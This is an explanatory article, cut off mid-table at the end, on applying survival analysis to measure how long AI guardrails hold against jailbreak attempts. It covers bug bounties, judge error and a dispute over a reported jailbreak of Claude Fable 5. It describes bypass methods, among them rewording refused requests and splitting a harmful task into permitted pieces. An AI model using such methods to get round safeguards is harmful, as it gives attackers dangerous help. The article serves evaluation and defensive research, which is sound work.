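# Measuring how long AI guardrails last before attackers break them

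## What guardrails do and why their lifetime matters

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes answers to what users type. Its abilities can be misused. A model that finds flaws in software helps engineers repair them, but it also helps thieves break in. Developers therefore add guardrails, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving prohibited help.

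A developer can offer the same model with and without such measures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this with Fable and Mythos, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong guardrails for cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos.

Attackers get past most guardrails eventually. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers found a way through the guardrails of every system they had examined. If nearly every guardrail can be broken, the time an attacker needs to break one is a more useful measure of its quality than whether it breaks at all. Survival analysis, the statistics of time until an event, already provides methods for this kind of problem. Medical statisticians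 use it to study how long patients live after a treatment, and engineers use it to study how long a machine part runs before it fails.

### Three kinds of guardrail

In refusal training, the developer shows the model many harmful requests together with suitable refusals, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) until it declines such requests by itself. The refusal comes from the same network that would write the harmful answer. The training works less reliably on requests unlike the examples. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrail research, mentions unfamiliar kinds of input and languages with little training text as known weaknesses.

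A jailbreak filter is a separate check that tries to block attempts to trick the model. It usually sits in front of the model, so that suspicious requests never reach it. Some early filters measured how unlikely a text was to be ordinary language. This worked against automated attacks that add gibberish to a request, though Wang and colleagues point out that it worked against little else. Other filters use classifiers, models that sort text into categories, and some inspect the model's internal activity while it processes the request.

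A misuse classifier checks incoming requests, outgoing answers, or both for prohibited content, disguised or not. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic built a pair of them. The company first wrote a "constitution", a list of principles that sorts content into allowed and prohibited classes. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but prohibits recipes for mustard gas. Anthropic then used a Claude model to help generate many requests and answers in every class, translate some of them into other languages, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. It trained one classifier for requests and one for answers on this material, adding a fixed set of harmless queries to keep the classifiers from blocking too much.

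These kinds of guardrails overlap in products. The classifiers that Anthropic launched with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 screen for both prohibited subjects and jailbreak attempts, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. When a classifier fires, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable. Anthropic also keeps the traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

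An attack has to get past all of these safeguards together. Wang and colleagues, who use the word "guardrail" only for the external checks, count a jailbreak as successful if those checks let the exchange through and the model still produces harmful content. A measured lifetime therefore applies to the combination of checks and model. The same classifier would probably fail sooner in front of a model with weaker refusal training.

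A guardrail that blocked every request would last forever but be useless. A guardrail's lifetime should therefore be reported with its false refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests it wrongly blocks. Anthropic's first prototype of the 2025 classifiers refused too many harmless queries to be practical. The improved version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. For Fable 5, the company deliberately accepted more false refusals. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a wide "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through.

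### Jailbreaks and the people who look for them

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model to give help its guardrails should block. Many jailbreaks unlock only one particular answer, and the attacker has to start again for the next. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a wide range of prohibited requests. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious harm often takes several steps and, as Anthropic notes in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, a broader technique is more likely to cover them all.

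Developers want to find jailbreaks before criminals do. In red teaming, people attack a system under controlled conditions to find its weaknesses. A bug bounty opens the search to outsiders and pays those who report a success. For its 2025 prototype, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden queries and offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to all ten with a single jailbreak. None of the 183 active participants succeeded, though together they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months.

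### What an attack success rate leaves out

Most comparisons of guardrails use the attack success rate, the share of attacks or target requests that succeed within a fixed budget. Anthropic tested its improved classifiers with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Of these, 86% succeeded against a Claude model with only refusal training, and 4.4% succeeded when the classifiers were added.

That is a large improvement, but no one could have predicted from it how long the system would hold against people who keep trying. Anthropic tested this in February 2025 by putting a guarded model online for a week and challenging the public to get answers to eight forbidden questions. No one got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with what the company judged to be a universal jailbreak.

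An attack success rate measured with a fixed budget of attempts doesn't show how early a guardrail fails. Suppose testers try two guardrails on 100 prohibited requests, with up to ten attempts at each request. Guardrail A fails on 50 of the requests at the first attempt and blocks every attempt at the other 50. Guardrail B blocks the first nine attempts at all 100 requests, then fails on 50 of them at the tenth. Both have an attack success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can make only five attempts per request gets 50 answers from A and none from B.

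The survival function keeps the information that the rate throws away. Let T be the amount of time or effort at which the break comes. Then

S(t) = P(T > t),

which is the probability that a guardrail is still unbroken after time or effort t. It starts at 1, before anyone has attacked, and from there it can only stay level or fall. In the example t counts attempts, and S(t) is the share of requests on which the guardrail still holds.

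| Attempts made | 0 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(t), guardrail A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| S(t), guardrail B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The attack success rate for a budget of ten attempts is 1 − S(10), which uses only one point on each curve, and the two curves meet there. Adding up S(t) from t = 0 to t = 9 gives the average number of attempts per request for an attacker who stops at the first success or after the tenth try. That average is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 attempts for A and 10 for B. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps), already treats the number of attack strategies tried up to the first jailbreak as a survival time.

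A survival curve still depends on how success is judged, as much as a success rate does. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks against three models. Attacks that used languages with little training text succeeded 96.0% of the time when answers were judged by keyword matching, but 2.7% when a language model graded them by stricter instructions. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two other attacks. In a separate experiment, the team drew 100 responses to each unaltered request, and the success rate reached 100% by keyword matching and 50% by the stricter grader. Repeating a request is evidently a form of attack, so a measure of an attacker's effort has to count repeated attempts.

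Rates from different tests are even harder to compare. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test from an industry consortium, reports that unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The previous version reported a gap of 19.8 points. The benchmark's makers warn against reading the smaller gap as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and evaluators all changed between versions.

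### What a delay is worth

The value of a guardrail that will eventually fail depends on what other people do before it fails. The UK AI Security Institute calls this period the "adaptation buffer", which runs from when defenders know of or anticipate a capability to when malicious users can put it to practical use.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, but once someone has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reaching it again drops fast. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Guardrails on the leading model don't restrict the cheaper models that later match it, but defenders can use the time before those models arrive to prepare. Toner's examples, offered only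 as a sketch, include helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had similarly argued that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

A guardrail delays attackers until it breaks or until an equally skilled model without working guardrails appears, whichever comes first. Suppose a developer releases a model with a dangerous new skill, an unguarded equivalent appears six months later, and defenders need four months to prepare. A guardrail that lasts one month leaves defenders three months short, while one that lasts five months gives them enough time. One that lasts two years still delays attackers by at most six months, because they will then have moved to the other model.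 This is a simplification, since a jailbreak that one expert finds and keeps secret does not make the skill widely usable, so the delay may continue after the first break.

Attackers may already be able to buy access to a comparable model with weaker guardrails. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the security research non-profit FAR.AI, measures the guardrails of four leading models by what an attacker would have to pay for a reliable jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack the testers ran, up to an estimated cost of $14,000 for a universal jailbreak. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each took less than $300 to break. If these less protected models can do the same harm, an attacker has little reason to spend $14,000 on the other two.

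Delay also gives developers time to detect attacks, a benefit that does not depend on the rest of society. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims instead to make them take so much time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts leaves a trace with each one, but this helps only if the developer is watching the traffic and can act on it.

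Extra time protects people only if they use it to prepare. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the preparations too hard, especially if AI advances quickly and several new threats emerge at once.

### Open-weight models

Guardrails work poorly on open-weight models, because the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download the model and run it privately. Refusal training is built into the weights, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques remove it cheaply. Jailbreak filters and misuse classifiers are separate programs that users can switch off. The developer also cannot patch weaknesses in copies that are already on other people's computers.

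Researchers from the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and defeated the built-in guardrails of every one, the university reported in *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the Institute, said open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

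Guardrails on open-weight models add almost nothing to the adaptation buffer, which comes from the lag before open models match closed ones. The Institute estimated that lag at four to eight months, using data up to the third quarter of 2025. The release of a capable open-weight model also cuts short any delay that guardrails on equally capable closed models were providing. Developers might avoid this by removing harmful material from the training data, so that the model never learns the dangerous skill. The Institute has seen early evidence that this can work without damaging harmless abilities, though it is unclear how precisely it can be done. An attacker would then have nothing to unlock, and the relevant measurement would be the effort needed to teach the model the missing skill.

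### What "500 hours" would have to mean

If a developer says a classifier lasts 500 hours, that could mean three months of work by one person or one hour each by 500 people. The total also depends on whose work is counted. For its week-long public test in 2025, Anthropic estimated about 3,700 hours of effort by the 339 people who got past at least one question, and more than 10,000 hours by all participants.

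The end point is just as open to dispute. Within days of Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. By the hacker's definition the guardrail had lasted a few days at most, while by Anthropic's it was still unbroken. Often no break is observed. Anthropic's bug bounty for Fable 5 ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, so we know only that the break, if there is one, comes later.

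How long a guardrail lasts also depends on who is attacking and which system they attack. The Institute's experts needed 10 minutes to break one system and more than seven hours to break another released six months later, and the Institute expects that a novice would take far longer. A figure of 500 hours from one group of testers, against one version of a classifier, might not hold for a different group or for the next version. What "this classifier lasts 500 hours" means, and whether it can be relied on for future attackers, depends on what counts as a break, how time is measured, who the attackers are, and how unfinished tests are treated.

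## What counts as a break, and which clock is running

Measuring a guardrail's lifetime requires choosing when the count starts, which clock to use, and what event ends the count. Developers often leave one of these unspecified. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, which describes the company's pre-release tests, predicts that the cybersecurity classifiers will withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This prediction specifies a clock and a type of attacker, but not whether one dangerous answer would end the count or only a universal jailbreak would.

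### Where the count starts

Attacks on a product usually begin before its public launch, even though the launch is the obvious time to start the clock. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute the final version of Fable 5's cybersecurity guardrails before release. Within a few hours, the Institute's testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions on topics such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably a whole task.

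If a break means getting an answer to a single question, this guardrail lasted a few hours from the testers' first access. Measured from the launch, it lasted no time, because the testers had already broken it. The Institute cautioned that the time its testers needed does not measure how robust Fable 5 is relative to other models, since they were adapting their methods to a new kind of task.

The count has to restart when the guardrail changes. Hours attackers spent on an old classifier are not part of its replacement's lifetime, but the attackers keep what they learned. In *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, the bug bounty programme 0DIN describes its job as testing every model against everything that has ever worked. A new guardrail can therefore fail on its first day to an attack that took months to develop against an older one.

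### Clocks

| Clock | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar days | Days since time zero | How many people are attacking, and how hard |
| Attacker hours | Working time, added up over all attackers | Differences in skill and automation |
| Queries | Requests to the guarded model | Preparation between requests |
| Turns | Exchanges with the model, including ones the attacker later undoes | The length and difficulty of each exchange |
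| Compute | Processing by the attacker's own AI models | Human work |
| Money | The cost of labour, model access and compute | Changes in prices, and work that people do for free |

Clocks such as attempts and hours don't convert at a fixed rate. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites an Anthropic test with 198,000 attempts in 1,700 hours, or about 116 an hour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Fable 5.1, reports that the contractor Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests in roughly 74 hours of testing, or about 88 an hour. A fully automated attack could run much faster than either.

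The word "attempt" can also mean different things within one study. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Claude models with several automated attacks. In one, an attacking model rewrites its prompt after each refusal, for up to 12 rounds in 8 parallel streams. The study counts all of these prompts, up to 96, as one attempt, but it also counts a single prompt with a fixed disguise as one attempt. A lifetime of 50 attempts could therefore mean anywhere from 50 to 4,800 prompts.

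A count of turns must also include exchanges that the attacker erased. In an internal Anthropic test, an attacking model can call the guarded model up to 400 times and rewind the conversation whenever a classifier blocks it. The final conversation may therefore be short even if the attacker has used most of its calls.

A dollar price can combine human work with computing costs, as FAR.AI's leaderboard does for a reliable jailbreak. But the price becomes outdated when computing gets cheaper or a better attacking model appears. If a study reports the hours, queries and compute behind the price, others can recalculate it later.

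### From attacker hours to calendar days

Attacker hours and queries measure exposure, the amount of attack a guardrail has faced. They are better than calendar days for comparing guardrails, since a weak guardrail can last for years if nobody attacks it. Defenders who need time to prepare still care about calendar days, so they have to convert exposure into days.

The conversion uses the hazard, which is the rate of a break now, given none so far. Suppose that the hazard of a guardrail is 0.01 per attacker hour and stays constant. Then

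calendar hazard = attack hours per day × hazard per attack hour.

The hours cancel, leaving a rate per day. If the hazard is constant, the mean lifetime is 1 divided by the hazard, and the probability of surviving t days is e^(−hazard × t).

| Attack hours per day | Hazard per day | Mean lifetime | Chance of surviving 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 × 0.01 = 0.20 | 5 days | 37% |
| 1 | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 | 100 days | 95% |

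The guardrail is equally strong in both rows, with a mean lifetime of 100 attacker hours. The rows differ only in how much the guardrail is attacked each day.

The number of attack hours per day is rarely constant. If E(t) is the total number of attack hours by day t, the probability of surviving to day t is the probability of surviving E(t) attack hours. E(t) grows quickly when a model becomes popular and stops growing when the developer takes it offline. If the public spent 1,000 hours a day attacking a newly launched model, they would match a 1,000-hour bug bounty on the first day.

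This conversion treats all attack hours the same. Twenty people who each spend an hour on the same obvious ideas achieve less than one person who works for twenty hours and learns from each failure. The Institute's testers had to find their first jailbreak of Fable 5 before they could extend it to longer tasks. Adding up hours therefore overstates the exposure when attackers duplicate each other's work, and it hides differences in skill.

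### One answer, a universal jailbreak or real help

The loosest definition of a break is a single prohibited answer. Franco, who heads an AI security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested guardrails with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from misinformation to cybersecurity. The strongest attack searched through many versions of a prompt and kept the promising ones. It succeeded on 5.02% of the requests against Fable 5, so an attacker who picked requests at random would need about 20 searches, on average, to succeed once. Successful attacks usually took one or two rounds of rewriting.

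By that definition, Fable 5's guardrails fail almost immediately, though this result combines subjects on which they perform very differently. Fable 5 did worse on misinformation than the other two models, but its failures on ransomware and on writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) were close to zero. A study that times the first prohibited answer should name the subject of that answer, because otherwise it may be timing only the weakest guardrail.

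A universal jailbreak is a stricter standard for a break, but definitions differ in how much it must unlock. In Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, it is a technique that unblocks most or all cybersecurity tasks at once. Under CNAS's definition, the same added text must work on many different requests, potentially in unrelated fields. Davies describes a recipe that consistently produces harmful and accurate information over the many exchanges a harmful project requires.

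They also differ in how long a task the technique must work on. CNAS measures this separately as "depth", from a single question to a long task the model carries out by itself. The Institute's early jailbreak of Fable 5 worked across several cybersecurity topics, but reliably only on single questions. Anthropic therefore wrote in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, that the Institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak. Someone who required only single answers could have recorded the break before launch.

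The strictest of these events is added capability, meaning the jailbreak lets an attacker do something harmful that other available tools would not. This event comes closest to the harm that guardrails should prevent. It is also the hardest to judge, because someone has to find out what the attacker could have done without the jailbreak.

Trajectory Labs' testers reported 11 candidate breaks in 74 hours of testing Fable 5.1, or about one every 7 hours. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and accepted none of them. In one case the model had found and repaired a flaw, which the rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had divided a task into requests that the rules also allow, without showing the model the overall aim. Only four of those ten sessions led to a working exploit, and in all four a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps.

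Counting working exploits gives four breaks, or one every 18.5 hours. Anthropic counts zero because the guarded model never completed an attack. That argument is reasonable, but the company was judging its own product, and an attacker may not care which model supplied which part. Testing whether the guarded model added capability would require checking whether the weaker model could have produced the same exploits alone. Anthropic writes only that it expects so.

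### Anthropic's severity scale

After Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which reviewers use to score cybersecurity jailbreaks on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Other tools already do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
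| Breadth | On how many kinds of attack does the technique work? | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the technique into a running attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can attackers obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

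The sum of the scores gives one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A score of zero for capability gain ends the process at CJS-0, regardless of the other axes. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example when no quick repair exists, but they can't lower it.

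CNAS proposes its own four axes: universality, depth, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, and how many people can obtain it. Unlike Anthropic's scale, the CNAS scale weighs long tasks separately but has no axis for the effort of turning a jailbreak into an attack. A jailbreak could therefore rank high on one scale and lower on the other.

Either scale could define an event, such as "the first jailbreak at CJS-3 or above", but capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw back then would have scored well above zero, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same output would score CJS-0.

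Suppose a tester finds a CJS-3 jailbreak on day 30. A reviewer who scores it that day records a lifetime of 30 days. A reviewer who first scores it two years later, when free tools do the same job, may record no break. Discoverability can have the opposite effect. A secret jailbreak scores zero for discoverability but gets the full score once somebody publishes it, which could lift it over the threshold even though neither the guardrail nor the technique has changed.

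If researchers scored each jailbreak against the tools available on the day it was discovered, and kept that score, the date of the break would stay fixed. To compare guardrails from different years, they would also need to use the same list of outside tools for each. Otherwise the later guardrail would appear to last longer only because the outside tools had improved.

The guardrail's rules can also change. Fable 5's classifiers blocked many requests to find flaws in software. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, lets everyone search source code for flaws, but not compiled programs. An answer that counted as a bypass in June could therefore be allowed in September.

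### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but it only partly tested Fable 5 itself. About 100,000 attempts by 5 June targeted a similar set of guardrails on Claude Opus 4.8.

Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a bypass. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny had used several AI agents and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not written some of these answers and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. It added that Pliny had talked the model out of its own refusals but not defeated the separate classifiers, which protect against the most dangerous misuse. 0DIN claimed that it already had 11 working jailbreaks before one made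 the news.

A different finding led to the withdrawal. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told government officials that its researchers had jailbroken the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

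The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it had cut off all users by about 10 p.m.

Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 software with known flaws. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request. According to her account in *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), the model refused to review the software for security problems but supplied repairs when the researchers asked for them. It had to find the flaws to repair them, so an attacker might learn where they were. Anthropic later disclosed that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

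The government regarded this as a serious failure. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, wrote that a highly credible partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* also reports a concern that Mythos's abilities would reach "people who shouldn't have them". An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level the government considered a national security threat.

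Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and denied that it gave attackers anything new. The company found the same flaws with less capable models, among them Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Moussouris argued that the researchers had not bypassed a guardrail at all, because defenders need this kind of help. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

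The two sides mostly agree on what the model did but disagree about which event counts as a break. Fable 5 refused the first request but gave much the same help when the researchers reworded it, so it is hard to deny that they got around the guardrail. Anthropic itself treats the reported cases as minor jailbreaks that reached only the safety margin of probably harmless requests. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) also counts the restriction as bypassed.

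Anthropic has the better public evidence on added capability, because it named other models that could do the same work. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and the other models had to match only what the Amazon researchers happened to obtain. The comparison could not show how much more a determined attacker might have got from the same technique. The government's order gave no details of the threat, so outsiders can't weigh its evidence in the same way.

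The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, but also refused harmless requests more often during routine programming. The lifetimes of the original guardrail are as follows.

| Event | Evidence | Lifetime from 9 June |
|---|---|---|
| One answer that the guardrail should block | Amazon's report reached officials on 11 June; 0DIN claims earlier successes | Two days at most, possibly zero |
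| A universal jailbreak for cybersecurity | Anthropic knew of none by 30 June | More than three days, with no break before withdrawal |
| Real added capability | Anthropic found none; the government saw a national security threat | More than three days by Anthropic's account, two days at most by the government's |

The two-day figures are upper limits because the researchers must have succeeded before Amazon called the government. The three-day figures are short because the withdrawal, a competing event, ended public attacks on that version.

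In its system card of 1 September, Anthropic reported that it still had no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5. The current version of the guardrail had then lasted 62 days, rather than the 84 days since launch, because the classifier changed when the model returned from about 18 days offline. "Critical" is also a narrower category than "universal", because a universal jailbreak that is very hard to find and use might not count as critical.

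### How false breaks add up

Even with a clear definition of a break, a human or AI judge has to decide whether each answer meets it. Suppose the judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as breaks, independently each time. If the guardrail never fails, the chance of getting through 100 attempts without a false break is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so about 63% of such runs will record at least one. With 500 attempts per run, over 99% of runs will.

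The same judge would raise an ordinary attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. A lifetime is more sensitive because it ends at the first recorded success, even if the judge recorded it by mistake.

False breaks can also hide real differences between guardrails. Let p be the chance that an attempt truly succeeds and f the chance that the judge wrongly accepts a failed one. If the judge misses no real successes, the recorded chance of a break at each attempt is

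p + (1 − p) × f.

Suppose that p is 0.001 for guardrail A and 0.0005 for guardrail B. Their true mean lifetimes are then 1,000 and 2,000 attempts. With f = 0.01, the recorded means fall to 91 and 95, so hardly anyone would notice that B lasts twice as long.

Jailbreak judges often do worse than this. In Franco's study, a fast automated scorer flagged apparent successes for review by a panel of five AI models, at least four of which had to agree before an attempt counted as a jailbreak. For the attack with up to 96 prompts, the panel upheld only 29.6% of the flagged successes against Fable 5 and 15.5% against Opus 4.8. For a one-shot attack, it upheld 54.1% and 55.2%. More prompts give the scorer more chances to err, which may explain part of the gap. But the tree search also used repeated prompts, and the panel upheld about the same share of its flagged successes as it did for the one-shot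 attack.

The panel members also disagreed with each other. Four rated between 58.3% and 66.5% of the reviewed answers as harmful, while the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated only 20.0% as harmful. A study with a single judge could therefore have found about three times as many breaks using any of the other four models as it would have using Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A second review greatly reduces false breaks when its mistakes are independent of the first judge's. If each judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, both wrongly accept the same one only 0.01% of the time, and the share of 100-attempt runs with a false break drops from 63% to about 1%. Real judges tend to misjudge the same misleading answers, so the improvement will usually be smaller. Stricter review also rejects some real breaks, which makes guardrails appear to last longer than they do.

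In Franco's study, the first scorer's verdicts also determined when an attack could stop early. If an attack stopped after a false success, reviewing the flagged answer afterwards could not show how many more prompts a real success would have taken. Testers can avoid this by continuing the attack until a reviewer confirms the break. If they can't continue, they know only that the guardrail had survived up to that point.

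## Guardrails that have not yet been broken

Many tests end with the guardrail unbroken because the testers run out of time or money. They know only that the break, if there is one, comes later. Statisticians call such a lifetime right-censored, because it lies to the right of the last observation on a time axis. A good estimate of how long guardrails last still has to use these results, even though "more than eight hours" is less precise than "nine hours".

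Suppose testers attack eight guardrails separately. Four break after 2, 5, 5 and 9 hours. The other four are still intact when testing stops after 3, 8, 12 and 12 hours.

If the testers ignore the unbroken guardrails, the median lifetime of the rest is 5 hours. That is too low, because the guardrails that last longest are the most likely to be left out. If the testers instead treat the end of each test as a break, the median is 6.5 hours. This is also too low, and it depends on how long they ran each test. If they had stopped every test after four hours, no guardrail could have had a recorded lifetime longer than four hours.

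An attack success rate has a similar problem. Half of the guardrails broke, but two of the others were attacked for less than 12 hours, so 50% understates the chance that a guardrail breaks within 12 hours.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimator

The standard solution in medicine is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which counts every guardrail for as long as somebody is attacking it. To survive nine hours, a guardrail must first get past hour 2, then hour 5 and then hour 9. The estimator takes the chance of getting past each of these points from the guardrails still under attack at that moment, and multiplies the chances together. In the notation of *Survival Analysis Part I*, a medical tutorial, the rule is

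S(t_j) = S(t_(j−1)) × (1 − d_j / n_j).

Here t_j is the time of the j-th break, n_j is the number of guardrails unbroken and under attack just before it, and d_j is the number that break at that time. S starts at 1.

| Hour | What happens | Under attack just before | Share that gets past | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One break | 8 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 3 | One test ends | 7 | | 0.875 |
| 5 | Two breaks | 6 | 4/6 | 0.583 |
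| 8 | One test ends | 4 | | 0.583 |
| 9 | One break | 3 | 2/3 | 0.389 |
| 12 | Two tests end | 2 | | 0.389 |

A test that ends without a break doesn't lower S, but it leaves fewer guardrails under attack, so each later break lowers S by a larger fraction. The break at hour 9 lowers S by a third because only three guardrails are still under attack. The median lifetime, the first time at which S is 0.5 or lower, is 9 hours, compared with 5 hours for the broken guardrails alone. The chance of a break within 12 hours is 1 − 0.389, or about 61%.

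The curve is rough because it is based on only eight guardrails. A standard 95% confidence interval for the last value of S runs from about 0.06 to 0.72. There is no estimate beyond 12 hours because nobody tested for longer.

Sometimes the curve never falls to 0.5. If the test that produced the break at hour 9 had instead ended at hour 9 without a break, S would have stayed at 0.583. Statisticians then report the median as "not reached", which here means that the estimated median is more than 12 hours. The testers could still report that 58% of guardrails survive 12 hours, or that at least a quarter break within 5 hours.

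The method depends on an assumption called independent censoring. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* explains that in medical studies, patients who leave must have the same future risk as similar patients who stay. Stopping a test after three hours because the tester's booked session has ended doesn't bias the estimate. But if the tester gives up because the guardrail seems unbeatable, the guardrails still being tested are weaker than average, and the estimated survival curve falls too fast.

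### When nothing breaks

If no guardrail breaks, the Kaplan-Meier curve stays at 1 until the end of the test. Engineers often estimate the mean time to a failure by dividing the total test time by the number of failures. In the example above, this gives 56 hours ÷ 4 breaks = 14 hours, if the hazard is constant. With no failures, the calculation divides by zero, a problem that AFIT's *Practical Bayesian Analysis for Failure Time Data Best Practice* describes for military equipment. The software in Quanterion's *Confidence Bounds on the Mean Time Between Failure* divides by one instead, as if a failure were imminent, but this is only a convention.

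A zero-break test can still rule out short lifetimes. If the hazard is a constant λ per hour, the probability of getting through T hours without a break is e^(−λT). The higher the hazard, the less likely this is. The 95% limit is the hazard at which the probability has fallen to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T.

The mean lifetime is 1/λ, so its lower bound is about T/3. To show that a classifier's mean lifetime is at least 500 hours, a developer needs about 1,500 hours of attacks in which none succeeds. NASA (2023) uses the same formula for electronic parts, with T as the number of parts multiplied by the hours each one ran.

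The bound means that if the mean lifetime were shorter than T/3, a test this long would end without a break less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the mean is probably close to T/3. A particular guardrail can also break well before the mean lifetime. With a constant hazard and a mean of 1,000 hours, half of all guardrails would break within 693 hours and one in twenty within 51.

### The Constitutional Classifiers prototype

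The bound suits Anthropic's test of its 2025 prototype because none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak. The classifiers protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted participants as active if they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

A report counted as a break only if each of its ten answers contained at least half as much relevant detail as a typical answer from a model without guardrails. A language model judged this using a marking scheme. Participants could usually revise a report once after learning which answers had passed. Of the 113 reports submitted, nine passed on more than six questions, but none passed on all ten. Some of these passes may exaggerate the danger, because Anthropic found that the best reports mostly exploited the marking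 scheme with long or innocently worded answers.

Anthropic's figure of "3,000 hours" for the test is the cautious end of an estimate. The company divided its usage logs into short time slots and counted every slot in which a participant sent a query. It chose the slot length to match the working hours that 69 participants had reported. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic warns that the total may be too high if participants exaggerated their hours.

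| Estimate of hours worked | Hours | 95% lower bound on the mean time to a break |
|---|---|---|
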